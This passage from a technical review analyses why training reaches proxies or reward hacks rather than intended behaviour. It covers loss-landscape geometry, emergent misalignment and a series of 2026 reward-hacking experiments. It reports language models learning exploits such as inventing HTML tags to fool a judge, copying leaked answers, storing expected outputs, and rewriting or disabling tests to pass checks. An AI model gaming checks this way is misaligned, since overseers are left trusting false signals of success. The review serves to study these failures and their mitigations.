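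This is good evidence that simple cues are easier to reach and stay at, but less direct evidence about volume. The retraining test uses gradient descent, so it measures basins of attraction and cannot separate the effect of volume from the effect of how the optimiser moves. Scimeca and colleagues measured shifts in raw parameter units, and a network with larger weights may tolerate a larger shift for the reason Dinh and colleagues describe.

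The experiments also fit only part of the geometric explanation. All the cues fit the training images equally well, so these are examples of case B. Paths of near-zero loss connect the colour rule to the orientation rule, so the two lie on the same ridge with no valley between them. Training stops at colour because moving along the ridge would not lower the loss.

Scimeca and colleagues explain the abundance of simple rules with an earlier theoretical result about random parameters. If K(f) is the length of the shortest description of a function f, the probability that randomly drawn parameters produce f is at most about

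2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b are constants and a is positive. If a = 1, a function that takes ten more bits to describe has a ceiling about a thousand times lower. This is only a ceiling, so some simple functions may be rare too. But random draws involve no gradients, which means that gradient descent cannot be the source of this particular bias. A search that drew random parameters until it found a setting that fitted the training data would choose each rule in proportion to its volume, and would therefore usually choose a simple one.

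### Where gradient ascent and random search part ways

The chance that gradient ascent reaches a rule is not proportional to the rule's volume. In the two-peak example, a broad base let gradient ascent climb to a thin tip from further away. A random draw that landed on the same base would usually miss the tip, and in many dimensions it would almost always miss.

An informal experiment in a forum discussion found that points with equal proxy scores can have different true scores depending on how the search found them. The experimenters used one small neural network as the true score and trained a second one on 50 of its values to serve as the proxy. They then took a million random points and moved each one 50 gradient steps up the proxy. The resulting points had lower true scores than random points with the same proxy score. When the experimenters trained the proxy to match the slopes of the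 true score instead of its values, the result reversed. The experiment searched over inputs, not over the parameters of a policy, but it gives a reason not to predict the outcome of gradient ascent from volume alone.

### A measure that survives rescaling

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that draws on algebraic geometry, has a measure of breadth that avoids the problem of infinite volume. It considers how fast the volume of good settings shrinks as the standard becomes stricter. Near an optimum, let V(ε) be the volume of settings with a loss within ε of the lowest. For small ε, ignoring logarithmic factors,

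V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ,

and λ is the local learning coefficient. A broader optimum has a smaller λ.

If the loss curves upward in all d directions, λ is d/2, and it is smaller if some directions are flat. In the two-weight network, the loss curves upward in one direction and is flat in the other, so λ = ½ at every perfect solution, whether the curvature is 2 or 100. Rescaling the weights changes the curvature but not λ. Dividing ε by 100 therefore divides the volume by 10 at each solution.

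The theory connects λ to learning through an idealised Bayesian learner, which keeps a weight for every parameter setting instead of following a single path. After n training examples with average loss L, it multiplies a setting's original weight by e^(−nL). Only settings within about 1/n of the lowest loss in a region keep much of their weight, and these fill a volume of about n^(−λ). The total weight of the region is then about e^(−nL) n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of this is

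nL + λ log n,

the region's free energy. The learner favours the region with the lowest free energy. A high loss costs more with every example, while the cost of a high λ grows only logarithmically.

Suppose a simple solution's loss is 0.01 higher than a complex one's, and its λ is 5 lower. The learner switches to the complex solution when 0.01n = 5 log n, which happens at n ≈ 4,170.

| Examples | Cost of the simple solution's extra loss | Cost of the complex solution's extra λ | Odds |
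|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 34.5 | 45 billion to 1 for simple |
| 3,000 | 30.0 | 40.0 | 23,000 to 1 for simple |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | Even |
| 5,000 | 50.0 | 42.6 | 1,700 to 1 for complex |

The odds are only illustrative, because the formula leaves out smaller terms such as the original weights. But they show how a gradual change in the amount of data can produce an abrupt change in behaviour. If the gap in loss were half as large, the switch would come at about 9,120 examples.

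If the intended behaviour scores higher by any fixed amount, this ideal learner will favour it given enough data, though a broader alternative delays this. If the two behaviours tie, as in case B, more data strengthens the learner's preference for the broader one. If training stops permanently at a worse solution, the cause must therefore be something the formula leaves out, such as the step-by-step movement of gradient training.

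### From the corner to the cheese

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends this theory to reinforcement learning. Its theorem gives the same formula, but n counts episodes and regret replaces the loss L. Regret is the gap between a policy's expected reward and the best possible expected reward. The theorem predicts that a learner will begin with simple policies that have high regret and move in jumps to complex policies with low regret.

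They tested this with a simplified version of the cheese maze, in which a mouse moves around an open 11-by-11 grid. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1, with a discount factor of γ. The cheese appears at a random square in a fraction α of episodes and in the top left corner in the rest. A convolutional network learned the task by ordinary policy gradient. Because there are only 14,520 possible states, they could calculate the exact regret at any point in training.

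In 25 runs with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, they estimated λ in three phases of behaviour:

| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean estimate of λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability | 28.4 |
| 2 | Takes a shortest path to the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126.2 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 328.7 |

Regret stayed roughly level within each phase, then dropped quickly between phases as the estimate of λ rose quickly. Elliott and colleagues call this pattern "opposing staircases".

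Going to the corner is a proxy that earns less reward than going to the cheese whenever the cheese can appear elsewhere. During the second phase, the policy was an example of case C, and stopping training then would have produced a mouse that went to the corner. But in these runs, further training led the mouse to the cheese. When α = 0, the cheese is always in the corner, so the two policies earn equal reward in training, and training ends with the proxy. When α = 1, the corner has no advantage and the corner phases do not appear.

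The discount factor also affected the stages. Across twelve combinations of α and γ, with 14 or 15 runs each, the first phase always began early. For α = 0.6, a formula fitted to the results puts the move from the first phase to the corner phase at about 740 gradient steps when γ = 0.97 and about 990 when γ = 0.98. Heavier discounting penalizes wandering more, which strengthens the incentive to leave the first phase. At γ = 0.99 with α at 0.6 or 0.7, the mouse went straight from the first phase to seeking the cheese. So training does not always pass through a simpler proxy, even when that proxy scores better than the current policy.

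The staircases are consistent with the theory, but they do not prove that a low λ caused the early phases. Policy gradient can also stall because of starting probabilities, and a policy that responds to the cheese's position would probably have a higher λ under any explanation. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet derived the behaviour of gradient training from the behaviour of the Bayesian learner. In environments with deterministic transitions, the theorem applies automatically to the best policies, but a proxy would be a worse local optimum, for which an extra condition must be checked.

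The timing of the switch is harder to predict because it depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward doubles the gap in regret and leaves λ unchanged, so a switch at 4,170 episodes would move to about 1,890, even though the mouse's task would be the same. The designer chooses the unit of reward, whereas the loss in supervised learning has a natural unit because it comes from probabilities.

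The estimates of λ are also rougher than the definition suggests. The researchers let the parameters wander at random around a trained network and recorded the average rise in regret. By the paper's formula and settings, a λ of 329 corresponds to an average rise of about 0.33, when the maximum reward is 1. The estimate therefore covers a fairly wide neighbourhood, not just the immediate surroundings of the optimum. It also fell gradually late in the third phase, although the policy hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues attribute this to the network representing the same behaviour more simply as training continued, so a single behaviour may have several values of λ.

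### When the broader solution also scores higher

A language model offers a more realistic comparison between two solutions to one training task. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. For instance, a model that learns to give bad medical advice may begin to praise extreme sexism or the superiority of AI. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) asked why models learn this general solution when they could learn only to give bad medical advice. They also describe a survey in which experts failed to predict this outcome.

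After training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, a model gave such advice about 60% of the time and gave misaligned answers to general questions about 40% of the time. Adding good advice on other subjects to the training data did not confine the misbehaviour to medicine. When one example in six was bad, the model still became generally misaligned. When about one in twelve was bad, the general misalignment disappeared, but the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

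The researchers obtained a narrow solution by adding a penalty for any change in the model's responses outside medicine. The penalty was the KL divergence, which measures how far the new model's word probabilities are from the original model's. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

They then compared the general and narrow solutions in three forms. One was a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal activations, and the others were two sizes of low-rank adapter, which adds the product of two small matrices to a set of frozen weights. For efficiency, they scaled each solution up and down and measured the loss on the medical examples at each size. The general solution reached a lower loss even when each solution had its best size, and its best size was typically smaller. For stability,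 they replaced the learned parameters x with

√(1 − ε²) x + εy,

where y is random noise at right angles to x. At every noise level they tested, the loss of the narrow solution rose more.

This test of stability partly avoids the problem with raw curvature. Multiplying one matrix of an adapter by 10 and dividing the other by 10 leaves their product unchanged. If the noise is scaled to the size of the matrix it disturbs, this rescaling does not affect the result. The general solution also had a larger effect, for its size, on the model's predictions of ordinary pretraining text, which suggests that pretraining had already given the model an efficient way to represent general misalignment.

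When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training from the narrow solution, both the steering vector and the adapters reverted to general misalignment. So the penalty had been keeping the model at the narrow solution, which was not stable under the original loss alone.

In this comparison the general solution is both broader and higher, since it has the lower training loss. This is case A if one regards the narrow behaviour as the target. The experiment therefore cannot show training favouring a broad solution over a higher, narrower one. The narrow solution, which is to give bad medical advice, is the smallest behaviour that fits the harmful data, but it is not an intended behaviour in any ordinary sense because no designer wants a model that does this.

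One conjecture about why general misalignment fits medical examples better is that a narrow model has to recognise medical questions, and its loss is very high on those it misses. Suppose the general model always gives the training answer a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69. A narrow model that gives it a probability of 0.6 on 95% of questions and 0.001 on the other 5% has an average loss of 0.83, although its average probability is higher. However, language models are usually very good at recognising medical questions, which weakens this explanation.

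Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, searched for better-behaved solutions that fit the training data equally well. They varied the learning schedule on one narrow dataset to push training towards different local minima, but found no strong runs that were better aligned in general at a similar or lower training loss. The failed search cannot rule out such a solution, but it doesn't support the idea that ordinary training had missed one nearby.

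It is uncertain how far these measurements apply to other models and tasks. Soligo and colleagues say that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they have not tested whether the measures can predict how a model will generalise. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment was sensitive to superficial features of the data. Differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples at first seemed to reverse it almost immediately. Once the researchers equalised the lengths, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

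## Whether reward hacks are sharp or broad optima

According to the geometric explanation, proxies should sit on broad optima and the intended behaviour on a narrow one. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) come close to arguing the reverse in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They propose that when a language model hacks its reward, training has often reached a sharp maximum of the proxy reward. If so, steering training towards flatter regions should lead to better behaviour.

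Their theory concerns reward models trained on comparisons between pairs of responses. The usual assumption is that a judge prefers response a to response b with probability σ(R*(a) − R*(b)), where R* is the intended reward and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. A reward model is accurate if it predicts these preferences well for the responses that the policy currently produces. The preference loss measures its errors as the average of −log q, where q is the probability that the reward model gave to the judge's actual choice.

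### From flat parameters to an accurate reward

The argument has three steps:

1. If small changes to the parameters barely lower the proxy reward, small changes to the outputs barely lower it either.
2. The intended reward is smooth, so it cannot differ much between two similar outputs.
3. If the proxy reward does differ a lot between two similar outputs, it must be wrong about at least one of them.

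For the first step, Ackermann and colleagues assume that outputs are points in a continuous space and the policy draws them from a Gaussian distribution with a fixed spread. The parameters determine only the centre of this distribution, and small changes to them can move it in any direction. They also assume that the slope of the proxy reward changes gradually across outputs. Under these assumptions, they prove an upper bound on the probability of a sharp pair, meaning two outputs within a distance δ of each other whose proxy rewards differ by more than K. The bound is lower at flatter optima.

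The second step assumes that the intended reward is Lipschitz, which means that two outputs a distance d apart differ in intended reward by at most Ld, for some constant L. If K is larger than Lδ, the proxy reward exaggerates the difference in every sharp pair. The preference loss then exceeds its lowest possible value by at least

2(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² × P(sharp pair).

Suppose two nearly identical summaries differ by at most 0.1 in intended reward but by more than 3 in proxy reward. A judge would prefer the better one at most 52.5% of the time, while the reward model predicts that one of them would be preferred over 95% of the time. If a tenth of all pairs were like this, the excess loss would be at least 0.037. For comparison, random guessing gives a total loss of 0.69.

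These results do not prove that the reward model is accurate at flat optima. Sharp pairs guarantee a minimum error, and flatness limits how often they occur. Removing them removes that minimum, but the reward model can still be wrong in other ways. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that their method avoids regions where the proxy reward is flat but incorrect, and that the method could even cause reward hacking if such regions exist.

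Several of the assumptions also fail for text. A language model chooses among discrete words and word fragments, so its policy is not Gaussian, and there is no obvious distance between two responses. If distance is measured by counting changed characters, the second step fails because the intended reward is itself sharp. A solution that ends in 42 and one that ends in 43 differ by a single character, yet at most one is correct. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance by meaning, perhaps using the model's internal representations, but they accept that the intended reward in reasoning tasks may still be discontinuous. The case for language models therefore depends on experiments.

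### Gradient norms and reference resets

Measuring sharpness directly takes a lot of computation, so Ackermann and colleagues track the gradient norm (the length of the gradient) instead. *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025) does the same. The gradient norm can stand in for sharpness because noisy training rarely sits exactly at the top of a peak, where the gradient is zero, and at a given small distance from the top, a sharper peak has a steeper slope.

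In the first experiment, Pythia 1B, a small language model, learned to summarise Reddit posts. A larger reward model supplied the preference labels and stood in for the intended reward. Training included a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model, and every 200 steps the researchers replaced the reference with the current policy, which they call a reference reset. After each reset, the gradient norm spiked and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient norm, the preference loss and the sharpness all fell. The researchers estimated sharpness as the largest drop in reward over 32 random shifts of the parameters. These measures rose and fell together in a single run with regular resets, so the result doesn't show that flatness made the reward model more accurate.

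Resets improved the summaries in most cases. The share of summaries that the larger reward model preferred to a reference summary rose from 62.2% to 78.1% for Pythia 1B, from 68.5% to 76.4% for Pythia 2.8B and from 54.1% to 70.2% for Qwen2.5 0.5B. Qwen2.5 1.5B did not improve, going from 82.5% to 82.0%.

Ackermann and colleagues found that weakening the KL penalty did not fully reproduce the benefit of resets, even though the two are equivalent in the ideal case. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal policy multiplies each output's probability by a factor proportional to exp(R/β). After k rounds the factor is proportional to exp(kR/β), the same as for one round with strength β/k. In their experiments, no fixed strength matched the resets, and a strength that declined on the schedule β/k helped but still fell short. In one comparison, runs with and without resets reached similar proxy reward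 after 1,200 steps, but the run with resets scored much higher on the larger reward model.

So two procedures with the same ideal end point led to different behaviour, which supports the idea that the path of training matters. It is less clear that flatness was the reason. Ackermann and colleagues also suggest that each reset keeps the policy near the good region it found in the previous round, which could help even if that region were no flatter than others.

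### Penalising steep slopes

Gradient regularization makes the preference for flat regions explicit by maximising

J − γ‖∇J‖²,

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate the effect of the penalty, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it and computes the gradient again.

The table compares this method to using a KL penalty and to using no penalty. For the instruction-following task, the figures are the share of responses that GPT-4.1 Nano preferred to a reference response. For school mathematics, they are the share of correct answers. All the trained models are Qwen2.5 models.

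| Task and source of reward | Model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, learned reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, learned reward model | 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, learned reward model | 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, fixed rule | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics, fixed rule | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
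| Mathematics, language model as judge | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, language model as judge | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Gradient regularization did best in every row, though some comparisons are weaker than others. For instruction following, GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the preferences for training the reward model and judged the final results, so the evaluation would not reveal its consistent mistakes. The researchers tuned the strength of the KL penalty for that task but not for mathematics. When they repeated the whole instruction-following procedure for the 1.5B model, gradient regularization did best with two of the three reward models, but reference resets did slightly better with the most accurate one, at 42.4% against 40.2%.

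The clearest reward hacking occurred when a language model judge, which saw the correct answer, scored each response from 1 to 5. Without a penalty, the judge's scores for the 0.5B model rose sharply, but the model's true accuracy peaked early and then collapsed. The model had learned to add excessive brackets and invent HTML tags, which confused the judge. The gradient norm increased as the hacking began.

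This exploit may well be sharp in the space of outputs, since deleting a few brackets could change the score a great deal. But a rising gradient norm is not good evidence of a sharp peak, because the gradient also grows when a policy switches to a broad one. In the one-parameter policy, the reward is steepest when half of the outputs succeed and flattens as more succeed. The gradient norm in the summarising experiment also spiked whenever the reward was rising quickly.

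Gradient regularization also helped on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems. The reward model's mistakes cannot have been the problem there, because the reward for correctness came from comparing each answer with the known solution. The 1.5B model reached 57.6% with gradient regularization and 54.8% without it. Between steps 250 and 1,000, the unregularized model improved slightly on the easiest group of questions, from 87.0% to 87.9%, but got worse on the hardest, from 15.2% to 14.3%. The regularized model improved on both.

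*Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) offers an explanation that does not depend on errors in the reward. It analyses sharpness-aware minimisation, a related method that moves the parameters to a nearby point where the objective is worse and takes the gradient from there. Ordinary training tends to make an already likely correct answer even more likely relative to a rarer correct one. Under stated conditions, the sharpness-aware update reduces this effect. The analysis does not require a Gaussian policy or a distance between outputs. In the paper's experiments, models became more likely to find at least one correct solution in 256 attempts, without losing accuracy on single attempts. Flatness-seeking methods may therefore help partly by reducing the advantage of outputs that are already common, which caused the stall in the 901-output example.

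### Sharp rewards for images

The theory suits images better than text, because pixel values vary almost continuously and a tiny change to a picture rarely affects how much people like it. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) studies diffusion models, which produce an image by gradually removing noise. The training methods it covers use the gradient of a reward model, passed back through the image, to update the diffusion model's parameters. The paper compares the resulting hacks to adversarial examples, which are images that a classifier gets wrong because of changes too small for people to notice.

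Kim and Sim measured how far the reward could fall when they altered an image slightly in the worst direction. During one training run with Stable Diffusion 1.5, this sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, two other models of human preference. Many things change together during training, so sharpness may not have caused these scores to decline. PickScore and ImageReward may also share some of the reward model's errors. Kim and Sim say that such metrics are imperfect and that their 17-person human study was too small to be conclusive.

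As a remedy, they train on the reward after a worst-case change to the image, to the diffusion model's parameters, or to both. With one existing method, ordinary training raised the reward model's average score on a standard set of prompts from 24.02 to 25.59, while PickScore fell from 21.02 to 20.96. Training with both kinds of change gave 26.67 and 21.12, so the flattened version also scored higher on the reward model it was trained on. If the hack had been a tall, sharp peak, avoiding it should have lowered that score. The improvement may therefore come partly from better optimisation, not only from avoiding hacks.

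Changing only the image or only the parameters also helped with most of the methods tested, and changing both usually helped most. This suggests that sharpness in the two spaces is related in practice, but not that one can replace the other.

### Two landscapes, opposite advice

A behaviour can be sharp in output space and still occupy a large volume of parameter space. For example, many parameter settings might make a model add brackets to every answer, even if the judge's score depends on the exact brackets. Rescaling the weights can also change the curvature in parameter space without changing the reward's accuracy. The findings about sharp rewards therefore do not refute the claim that proxies have more volume.

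The two pictures lead to opposite recommendations about gradient regularization. In the two-peak landscape, with γ = 0.5, training would climb J − 0.5(J′)² instead of J. The slope on the side of the thin intended peak reaches about 2, so the penalty there also reaches about 2, twice the height of the peak. This creates a valley around the intended peak, deepest near x = 5.7. Runs that start between about 5 and 5.7 would reach the intended peak without the penalty but cannot cross the valley with it, so the share of successful starts drops from 8% to under 3%. On the proxy peak, the penalty never exceeds 0.03, which is too small to create such a valley.

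Gradient regularization made models better in all seven rows of the table, whereas it should have made them worse if intended behaviours were usually the narrower peaks. This counts against the geometric explanation for these tasks, though only for behaviours the models could already reach. The experiments provide little evidence about an intended behaviour that a policy almost never produces, because training seldom gets close enough to such a peak for its steepness to matter.

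### Errors that repeat across prompts

Two kinds of hack could explain the mixed evidence. Hacks that exploit a learned reward model's mistakes may often be sharp, because they depend on odd details of particular responses. Simple rules that raise the score almost everywhere, such as "write more", may be broad. This is a hypothesis, and none of these experiments measured the sharpness or volume of both kinds.

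A length bonus is an example of a broad error that the theory could fail to cover. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 for every word, although length has no effect on the intended reward. Adding 10 words raises the score by only 0.1, so similar responses get similar scores and there are no sharp pairs. Adding 300 words raises it by 3, enough for the reward model to assign a 95% probability that a padded response is better than an equally good short one. Ackermann and colleagues' experiments with learned reward models were very unlikely to reveal this problem, because they limited responses to 106 tokens, or fewer than 100 words of typical English.

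An independent test used a hack that works on every problem. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems with the correct answer hidden in the prompt. As Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, the answer appears in this setting disguised as a problem's identification number, so a model can earn the reward by copying it. Deng and colleagues measured true performance on problems without the leak:

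| Method | Best true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |

Both flatness-seeking methods delayed the hack but did not prevent it. This would be expected if copying the number were a broad optimum, but the hack also earned a higher proxy reward, about 0.9, while honest solutions never earned much more than 0.5. For a model of this ability, the hack was an example of case A, and a preference for flat regions would have had to outweigh this large difference in reward. The study is preliminary and covers one model and one task.

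The closest comparison of broad and isolated errors comes from a much smaller model. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the checking program accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. The researchers kept the checker's error rate fixed and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, about 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. After training, the average was 2.5% when each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem and 16.0% when a single wrong answer was accepted on all 64.

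The difference arises because the problems share parameters. Training on a problem that accepts a wrong answer raises that answer's probability on the other problems too, and training on a problem that rejects it lowers the probability. Almost every other problem therefore makes an isolated error less likely, while no problem does this to a universal error. When the researchers gave every problem its own parameters, the number of problems that shared an error no longer mattered.

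The difference between broad and isolated errors was more reliable than the direction of change. The universal error ended between 2% and 56% across the ten runs, with a median of 11%, slightly below its starting level. At a learning rate three times as high, it rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. At the two highest learning rates that Li and colleagues tried, even isolated errors increased. Breadth here means the number of problems on which an error is rewarded, not its volume in parameter space or the flatness of its peak. The result still suggests a reason, separate from volume and flatness, why training might remove errors that a checker rewards only on isolated problems and keep those it rewards everywhere.

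## When language models discover exploits during training

The multiplication experiment used a tiny model and a checker with planted errors. Larger language models learn to write programs under similar conditions, because an automatic checker with a loophole gives full marks to both correct solutions and exploits. Researchers can track both behaviours during training to see which takes over first. In several experiments from 2026, models solved problems honestly for some time before an exploit took over, and some models never learned the exploit.

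### Equal rewards, unequal success rates

The largest of these experiments is in *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), by a different team from the Deng and colleagues who trained a model on mathematics problems with leaked answers. *SimHack* reports 325 GRPO training runs of Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, on programming problems from the practice website LeetCode. Each run had one of two loopholes. In 305 runs, the checker also accepted a program if it passed a test the model had written. In the other 20, it accepted any program that passed the example tests shown in the prompt, so a program could pass by storing the expected outputs.

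The reward was 0.5 for a program that compiled, plus 3 for passing either the real tests or the loophole check. A correct program and a successful exploit therefore both earned 3.5, which is a tie between single outputs. Policies rarely tie, however, because the height of a policy is its average reward. If all programs compile and honest ones succeed with probability s, then

- a policy that always solves honestly averages 0.5 + 3s;
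- a policy that always exploits successfully averages 3.5.

The gap is 3(1 − s), or 2.7 when the model can solve a tenth of the problems. The exploit is therefore an example of case A unless the model can solve every problem, in which case the gap disappears and the exploit is an example of case B. Experiments like this can show which behaviour training reaches first, but not that training can miss an intended behaviour that scores higher.

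### Starting rate and onset

Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled outputs are hacks, or the last step if a run never reaches that level. They found that a policy that hacked more often at the start could take substantially longer to reach onset than one that hardly hacked at first. The same starting policy could also reach onset at very different times, depending on the training settings and on chance.

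They contrast this with an earlier result in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, which they cite as Li, 2026. In that experiment, Llama 3.2 1B wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden reward for including a particular word. Each word had its own training run of 100 steps.

| Rewarded word | Stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
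|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

More common words generally took over sooner. "Tuesday" appeared in 47.7% of the stories by step 100, so an exploit's rarity may only delay it. The three lowest percentages match one, two and three occurrences in 640 stories, so the order of the rarest words could easily be due to chance.

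The two findings are compatible. Prime Intellect changed the rewarded word and kept the model, prompt and settings the same, whereas Deng and colleagues compared different starting policies, which can also differ in how fast hacking grows. For example, a policy that starts out hacking 1% of the time and doubles that rate every ten steps would reach 50% after about 56 steps. A policy that starts at 0.1% but doubles every four steps would reach that rate after about 36.

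A starting rate of hacking can also mislead if it includes failed attempts. Deng and colleagues counted failed attempts as hacks in the runs where the model could write its own test. Failed attempts get little reward, so training should at first make them rarer. A policy with many failed attempts and few successful ones could therefore start with a high rate and still reach onset late.

At the start of the runs with visible example tests, faulty algorithms were fairly common among programs that passed only the examples, and programs with stored answers were much rarer, but stored answers eventually dominated training. A likely reason is that storing answers works on every problem with visible examples, whereas a faulty algorithm that happens to fit one problem's examples doesn't help on the next. This would be the same effect as in the multiplication experiment.

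### More samples, different order

Deng and colleagues varied the number of rollouts, or sampled outputs, per prompt. Hacking could start earlier with more rollouts, and they suggest this is because a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare hack. If one output in 1,000 is a hack and each training step covers 16 prompts, the chance that a step includes at least one hack is about 23% with 16 rollouts per prompt and 64% with 64.

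GRPO's scoring probably adds to this effect. The algorithm divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards for the same prompt. If one of n rollouts succeeds and the others all earn the same lower reward, the success gets an advantage of √(n − 1). Averaged over the n rollouts, this contributes √(n − 1)/n to the update. For a success with a small probability p, a group contains one about np of the time, so the expected contribution is about

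p√(n − 1).

Going from 16 rollouts to 64 roughly doubles this number. The same calculation applies to a rare correct solution, so more rollouts speed up the learning of any rare success, whether or not it is an exploit.

The order of the prompts also affected when hacking began. When training started with problems the model could already solve, hacking began earlier than with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems to the end, when the model produces few correct solutions to compete with hacks it has already discovered.

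The researchers built a simulator to predict the onset of hacking without a full training run. For each prompt, it tracks the probabilities that the model solves the problem, hacks it or does something else. At each step, it samples outcomes for some prompts and uses them to update the probabilities for all prompts. The researchers fitted these updates to ten runs of the smaller model, then predicted the onset for eight training recipes with the larger one. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Using five real runs of a recipe to predict the median of five others gave an error of 23.5%, so chance alone can shift the onset considerably.

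One of the eight recipes makes the average error look slightly too low. It used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ instead of the usual 7 × 10⁻⁵, and both methods of predicting its onset had an error of exactly zero. This would happen if none of its runs reached onset and all were counted as lasting to the final step. Without this recipe, the simulator's error is 12.9%. The zero error also suggests that the lower learning rate delayed hacking past the end of training, though a lower rate would normally slow honest learning too.

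The researchers then used the simulator to choose four hand-designed prompt orders and tested them in real training. On average, onset came 96.6% later than with four baseline orders, and the rate of correct, honest solutions before onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms. The baselines included the easy-first order, so the improvement over a random order may be smaller.

This result shows that when hacking takes over does not depend only on the shape of the reward landscape. The reordered runs used the same problems and the same reward, so the landscape of expected reward over the whole set was unchanged. Changing only the order of the problems nearly doubled the time before hacking took over.

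### Models that do not find the exploit

Models do not always learn an available exploit, even if it would earn more reward. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle that involved combining numbers to reach a target. The models could also earn the reward by altering the problem or the program that checked the answer. Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to do this, while the other six got better at the puzzle.

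The researchers then took models that had not learned to hack and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 worked examples from o4-mini, an OpenAI model that sometimes cheated when it could not find a solution. They had kept every example that passed the checker, including those that cheated, which made up about 1.2% of the total, or fewer than 200. The fine-tuned models still almost never hacked, but when they went through reinforcement learning, most of the larger ones learned to hack within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached peak hacking rates of 80% to 90% during training. Llama 3.1 8B still did not learn the exploit, and the smaller models mostly did not either.

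A follow-up experiment with three small models kept the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share that showed cheating. Hacking began later when the share was 5% than when it was 10% or 20%. For Llama 3.2 3B, the share affected only the timing, and the hacking rate eventually reached about 80% at every share. For the two Qwen models, the 5% share also led to a lower final rate.

These results are evidence that starting probabilities matter, because a few demonstrations changed the outcome while the reward stayed the same. They also suggest why a measured starting rate can predict the outcome poorly. Two models may both show no hacks in a test of a few hundred outputs, even if one is 100 times as likely to hack as the other.

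The type of exploit probably also depends on the starting policy. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B disabled the check, whereas Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to hack without the demonstrations, changed the target to a number it could reach. Both exploits earned full reward. The models also differ in size, which confounds the comparison, but Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the demonstrations taught a specific method as well as a tendency to cheat.

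As hacking increased, some models stopped giving correct solutions they had previously been able to find. In those runs, the models first learned the intended behaviour, and training then replaced it with one that received more reward.

### Failed exploits, honest solving, successful exploits

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, saw a similar reversal with an additional stage at the start. They trained Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO on medium and hard LeetCode problems, with the same reward of 0.5 for compiling and 3 for passing the tests. The models could rewrite the tests, but the prompt did not suggest it. Training went through three phases:

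1. For about the first ten steps, many outputs rewrote the tests, but the new tests contained real checks that the model's own program failed.
2. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly stopped rewriting the tests and tried to solve the problems, with little success.
3. After about step 25, they rewrote the tests again, this time without any real checks, and this successful exploit took over.

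The pattern appeared in both models, with five random seeds for each. The models attempted the exploit first, but honest solving became common through training before the exploit did.

This order fits the softmax calculation. The successful exploit corresponds to the rare best output in the 901-output example, and honest solving corresponds to the mediocre one. In these runs, the proxy optimum had the higher reward but took longer to reach.

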